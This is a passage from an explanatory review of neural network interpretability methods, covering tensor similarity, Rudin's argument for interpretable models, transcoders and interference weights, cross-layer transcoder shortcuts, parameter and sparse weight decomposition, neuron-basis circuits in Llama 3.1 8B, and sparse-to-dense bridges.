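Most of these comparisons use versions of one network at different times, when units largely keep their places, so they help in studying training but reveal little about separate runs. One exception used a second house-number network with a different random start and different training pictures. The researchers isolated the change in its weights when it learned 9, then compared the first network with that change. The similarity fell when the first network forgot 9 and recovered when it relearned the digit,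 so the two networks must have learned 9 in partly the same way.

Random inputs may also represent real ones poorly. The researchers trained five small networks on each of nine kinds of input to find the second-largest of four numbers. Tensor similarity correlated strongly with the similarity of actual outputs for eight kinds (above 0.9), but less so for the ninth (0.61), in which the last number was always −10. Many weights had little effect on the outputs for those inputs but still counted in the comparison. The networks could not distinguish x from −x, so for six of the nine kinds they got only about half the answers right or fewer. Much of this check therefore used networks that had not mastered the task.

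An informative way to test repeatability would be to train many bilinear networks on the same set of digits with different initial weights, on separate halves of the data, and with randomly shuffled labels. If networks trained from different initial weights and on different data were still similar, and more similar than networks trained on shuffled labels, the task would explain that similarity. Tensor similarity would suit this test, but it can't compare most networks in use today, or NeuroView networks, whose sigmoids are not polynomials.

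## Whether a special architecture is needed

Most networks in use have none of the designs described so far, so readable weights alone do not justify building a special network. The full argument for doing so has five premises:

1. People need to know how hidden units feed a network's decisions.
2. Explanations produced after training can misdescribe this.
3. A suitable architecture can make the account exact.
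4. The cost of that architecture is acceptable.
5. What people learn from it applies to the systems they use.

The impossibility theorem for attribution scores supports the second premise, but only for one family of methods. The third premise holds in a narrow sense, since NeuroView gives exact direct effects and bilinear layers give exact interactions between pairs of inputs. But an exact account can be too long to use. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which can be well defined even though no person could work through it.

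### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in a 2019 paper about high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment. She argued that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that matched it on every input would be an equivalent model and make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that matches on 90% of inputs is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell that it is wrong for them.

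Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. A three-rule model did about as well on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin argued more generally that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one.

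Barbiero and colleagues write her proposal as a training problem, which is to minimize prediction error subject to the model being interpretable to a particular user. What counts as interpretable then depends on the user, so a rule that suits a statistician may not suit a judge.

### Objections

The inputs in the COMPAS example, such as age and prior offences, already mean something. A pixel or a fragment of a word means little by itself, so a network has to construct its own intermediate quantities. An architecture that displays these quantities doesn't explain them. Even if a simple model that performs well exists, that doesn't help much if training can't find it.

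Rudin's first argument applies to explanations that use a second model to approximate the first, not to measurements of the first model itself. If removing a hidden unit changes an answer, that is a fact about the network, whatever its architecture. Such facts can still mislead, as the studies of compensation showed.

Other critics doubt that researchers should look for mechanisms at all. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large networks resemble other complex systems, which people rarely understand part by part, and that there may be no explanation of one that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended studying broad patterns of activation instead. Gao and colleagues, who trained the weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, acknowledge that capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In the experiment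 on apartment prices, people who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing its large mistakes.

These objections count heavily against explaining a whole network unit by unit, but less against asking narrow questions about mechanism. For example, predicting whether a ski resort classifier will fail on a bare hillside requires finding out whether it relies on snow or on ski lifts. The question is whether finding that out requires a special architecture.

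### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer in a transformer. It learns to produce the layer's output from the same input, using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a way to trace circuits through transcoders.

Each transcoder unit reads one direction in the residual stream and writes another. The direct influence of an early unit on a later one is therefore

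(early unit's activation) × (its write direction · the later unit's read direction).

The first factor depends on the text, but the second is the same for every text. A table of the second factors, often called virtual weights, would be a weight-based explanation of how the MLP layers feed one another. (Connections through attention layers do depend on the text.)

The table is full of misleading entries. Suppose the residual stream has only two channels. A "snow" unit writes (1, 0), a "contract law" unit writes (0.8, 0.6), and a later "skiing" unit reads (1, 0) and computes ReLU(input − 0.9). The virtual weights into the skiing unit are 1 from snow and 0.8 from contract law, but the 0.8 makes contract law look more important than it is. If each early unit has an activation of 1 when it is on, snow alone gives the skiing unit an activation of 0.1, and contract law alone gives it 0. The connection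 from contract law exists only because the directions had to share two channels, and it affects the skiing unit only in the rare text about both subjects.

These are the interference weights that weight-sparse training is meant to rule out. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider them a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general instead of on one example. The researchers turned to attribution graphs, which map how units influenced one another on a single prompt, mainly to avoid these weights.

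Ignoring small weights doesn't solve the problem. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability research, examined a small trained transformer and found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Keeping only the large weights can therefore discard an important connection and retain a useless one. The note uses two better measures, effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much a weight affects the function the model computes, and helpfulness is the change in loss when that weight alone is removed. In the skiing example, the contract-law connection is large but has almost no effectiveness.

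*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks connections with a learned score instead. In a toy model with 16,384 virtual weights, deleting the lowest-ranked ones reduced the loss, so some of the interference had been increasing it.

Another approach gives more weight to connections between units that are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) warns that the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the originals and depend on the text used to adjust them. Measuring effectiveness also requires knowing which activations occur in practice. Transcoders thus provide a fixed table of connections, but a reader needs data to judge which entries are reliable.

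### When a transcoder skips a step

The same feature often gets stronger over several layers, which makes circuits long and repetitive. Cross-layer transcoders shorten these circuits by letting a unit read at one layer and write to the output of that layer and every later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, published in 2026, shows that this can also remove steps that the model actually computes.

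The demonstration uses a network with known weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. This takes two steps, because i depends on the results of the first layer.

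The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any units in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in which four units each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true" and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. In the transcoder's circuit, i doesn't depend on e, f, g or h, but in the real network, cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer.

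Training encourages the shortcut because it penalizes active units. If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, the real computation uses three active units (e, g and i), while the lookup table uses one. Once a unit is active, writing to another layer adds little or nothing to the penalty. An ordinary transcoder can't use this shortcut because its units write only to their own layer.

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, as one would expect if its early units were doing computation that the model does in later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained in a comparable way had similar numbers of active units in every layer. The two kinds of transcoder also sometimes led to very different explanations of the same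 behaviour.

### Splitting the weights themselves

A transcoder replaces part of the network. Parameter decomposition keeps the network and splits its weight matrices into pieces that add up to the originals. For example,

(3, 1; 1, 3) = 2 × (1, 1; 1, 1) + (1, −1; −1, 1).

The first piece responds to the sum of its two inputs and the second to their difference. Suppose this matrix only ever receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). On (1, 1) the difference is zero, so removing the second piece still gives the correct output, (4, 4). Likewise, removing the first piece on (1, −1) still gives (2, −2). Splitting the matrix into its four separate entries would also reproduce it exactly, but both inputs would then need all four.

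*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for splits of this kind in the 24 matrices inside a small language model's layers. Each piece reads one direction and writes another. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each position in the text, and training keeps these estimates as low as possible. The method uses adversarial ablation to check that unneeded pieces can be removed.

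The adversarial ablations guard against decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a separate piece for every training example, each giving the right output when used alone, and would reveal nothing about the network. It would fail the test because restoring some of the other pieces would ruin the output.

The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average position needed 205. Whether those 205 are enough depends on the standard. The original model's loss was 2.71, and the loss with every piece in place was 2.72. Scaling each piece by its estimated necessity raised the loss to 2.99, a level the original had reached after 9% of its training. Removing some combinations of pieces also substantially changes the output. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the KL divergence from the original's output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.

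After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 55%. A circuit of 14 pieces predicts the bracket when everything else is removed, but fails completely under the stricter test, in which an adversary chooses what to remove. A circuit trained to withstand the adversary on the shorter text "< u" has 162 pieces. The small circuit still includes pieces that the full model relies on, because removing just two of them from the full model lowered the probability to 5%.

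The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing what one piece writes so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples had fewer side effects, even though the researchers had chosen the task because it suited their method.

The method has been hard to apply to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix from each of three models into pieces. They showed a language model five passages, four of which used the same piece, and asked it to find the odd one out, which guessing would get right 20% of the time.

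| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition with adversarial removals | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder treated as a decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Their method ties each piece of the matrix to a feature of the model's activations, so that both switch on together. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the whole model's, which gives a much more direct training signal in a deep network. However, they dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, so their pieces are easier to recognize but less protected against the lookup-table problem. The adversarial method was only a baseline here, and its designers might have tuned it better.

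### Sparse weight decomposition

None of these pieces is sparse in the sense of a weight-sparse transformer, because each can read from and write to every channel. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) proposes replacing a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. The columns of A and rows of B define a new layer of linear units, each with few incoming and outgoing connections. For example, if four inputs connect to four outputs with 16 weights that all equal 1, a single unit can add up the inputs and pass the total to every output, using eight connections.

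Most matrices don't factor so neatly. The method fixes the number of non-zero entries and chooses A and B to minimize the average squared difference between xW and xAB, where x is a list of activations from sample text. It alternates between improving A and improving B.

Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time in several models, the largest being Qwen3.5-27B. Their replacements matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of the data, and the resulting circuits needed fewer connections to reproduce the same behaviour. Part of the difference in connections comes from how they are counted, since a transcoder unit counts as having thousands. Counting connections is still reasonable, because a reader has to trace them. Exact factorizations with dense factors also needed more connections than the sparse replacements, so the gain comes from sparsity and not from factoring alone.

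They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, keeping about a third as many non-zero weights.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse decomposition | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| The same, after adjusting the non-zero weights | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse weights from the start of training | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

The decomposition appears to need about 140 times fewer tokens than sparse training, but it started with a model that OpenAI had already trained, and the token counts exclude that training. The comparison also used mild sparsity, with about 68% of the weights at zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Adjusting the weights after the decomposition produces a slightly different model from GPT-2, which brings back part of the problem the method was meant to avoid.

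A hidden unit with few connections does not necessarily have a simple role. Yan and colleagues found that units feeding an MLP's non-linear step interact with one another, and they caution against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning.

### Circuits made of ordinary units

All these methods rest on the assumption that a network's own hidden units are a poor basis for explanation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with about 459,000 MLP units. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 to test it. They scored every unit, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fixed the rest at their average activations.

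A circuit of about 200 units preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing the circuit eliminated almost all of that preference. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Two changes in method removed the advantage that earlier comparisons had found for learned features. Those comparisons examined an MLP layer's output, after a final matrix has mixed the units together. Using the activations before that matrix made circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats each non-linear step as multiplication by the factor it applies on the current input. This closed the remaining gap and took one gradient calculation instead of ten.

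The connections were much less sparse than the units. Preserving just over 80% of the model's preference took about 100,000 connections, while the weight-sparse model's circuit for closing a quotation mark had nine. The researchers say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

Individual units can still be informative. The researchers asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used the scores to pick out 257 units, then chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" unit changed the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence of an intermediate step in an unmodified network.

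Learned features may differ little from ordinary units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". Some features do separate meanings that a single unit combines. When a model was about to write "red", two transcoder features separated the different meanings of one hidden unit, and a combination of only four units could reproduce each feature's output. A small circuit of ordinary units can therefore contain units with several meanings.

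### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues tried to use a weight-sparse transformer to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translation in either direction. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that begin in one model and continue in the other.

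They tested the bridges on two tasks. In the first, they gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark and changed one channel of the sparse model to the value it takes for a single mark. When they translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

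Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The dense model had four layers, and they picked the channels by hand. The tests also don't establish that the two models compute in the same way. A bridge that identifies the dense model's direction for "single quotation mark" could produce the first result even if the models work out the type of mark differently. A better test would use the sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake and then look for it in the dense model. A similar test has already succeeded without a bridge, when the long lists that caused errors in the sparse bracket counter also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

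The researchers suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, rather than on everything a large model does. They also hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, survey the wider field and conclude that large models can have an interpretable structure and still perform competitively. The results for the designs they describe are more mixed. Codebook features, which replace hidden activations with combinations from a fixed list, have results only for fairly small models and a few tasks. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks put a readable curve on every connection, but tend to be slower, less stable and less accurate than ordinary networks as they grow. Some concept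 bottlenecks for language models preserve performance by adding a side channel that bypasses the named concepts, which leaves part of each decision unexplained.

Barbiero and colleagues make the stronger claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design, and report that their language models match equivalent opaque ones. This result is evidence that interpretability need not reduce performance when everything else is equal, but it doesn't establish that the same design would perform as well as the most capable models.

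The largest example from a developer is probably Steerling-8B, which the start-up Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has eight billion parameters, far more than the small transformers used in most of this research, and passes its predictions through a layer of concepts. A concept layer near the output has the same limitation as a short readout, because the layers that compute the concepts remain hard to read.

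The survey calls a design intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the answer. Ordinary hidden units are on that path too, so they fail the definition only if people can't interpret them. The Dallas example suggests that people sometimes can. The boundary between built-in and post-hoc explanation is therefore less sharp than the survey implies.

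### Cost and transfer

Whether the overhead of a special architecture is acceptable depends on how much of the network has to be readable. Short readouts and bilinear layers add little overhead, but they make only the last step and the form of interaction readable. Tracing a decision through every layer has so far required weight-sparse training, which takes far more computation. The overhead is reasonable for the first two designs but currently unacceptable for a leading language model with few connections.

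The last premise is true by definition if people use the interpretable model itself, as Rudin recommends. A hospital that deploys a sparse classifier doesn't need its findings to apply to any other network. The premise is much weaker for a language model already in use. Some findings carry over, including the confusion caused by long lists and the effect of the word "christianity" on toxicity scores. Others might not, because equally accurate networks can rely on different colours, as the ordinary and NeuroView versions of VGG-11 did.

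Anyone applying a finding from a special network to an ordinary one must therefore test it there, usually by changing the ordinary network's inputs or ablating its units. Special networks can still help without any change to the deployed system's architecture. They can suggest what to test, and small ones with known circuits can expose faults in the methods, as the Boolean example did.
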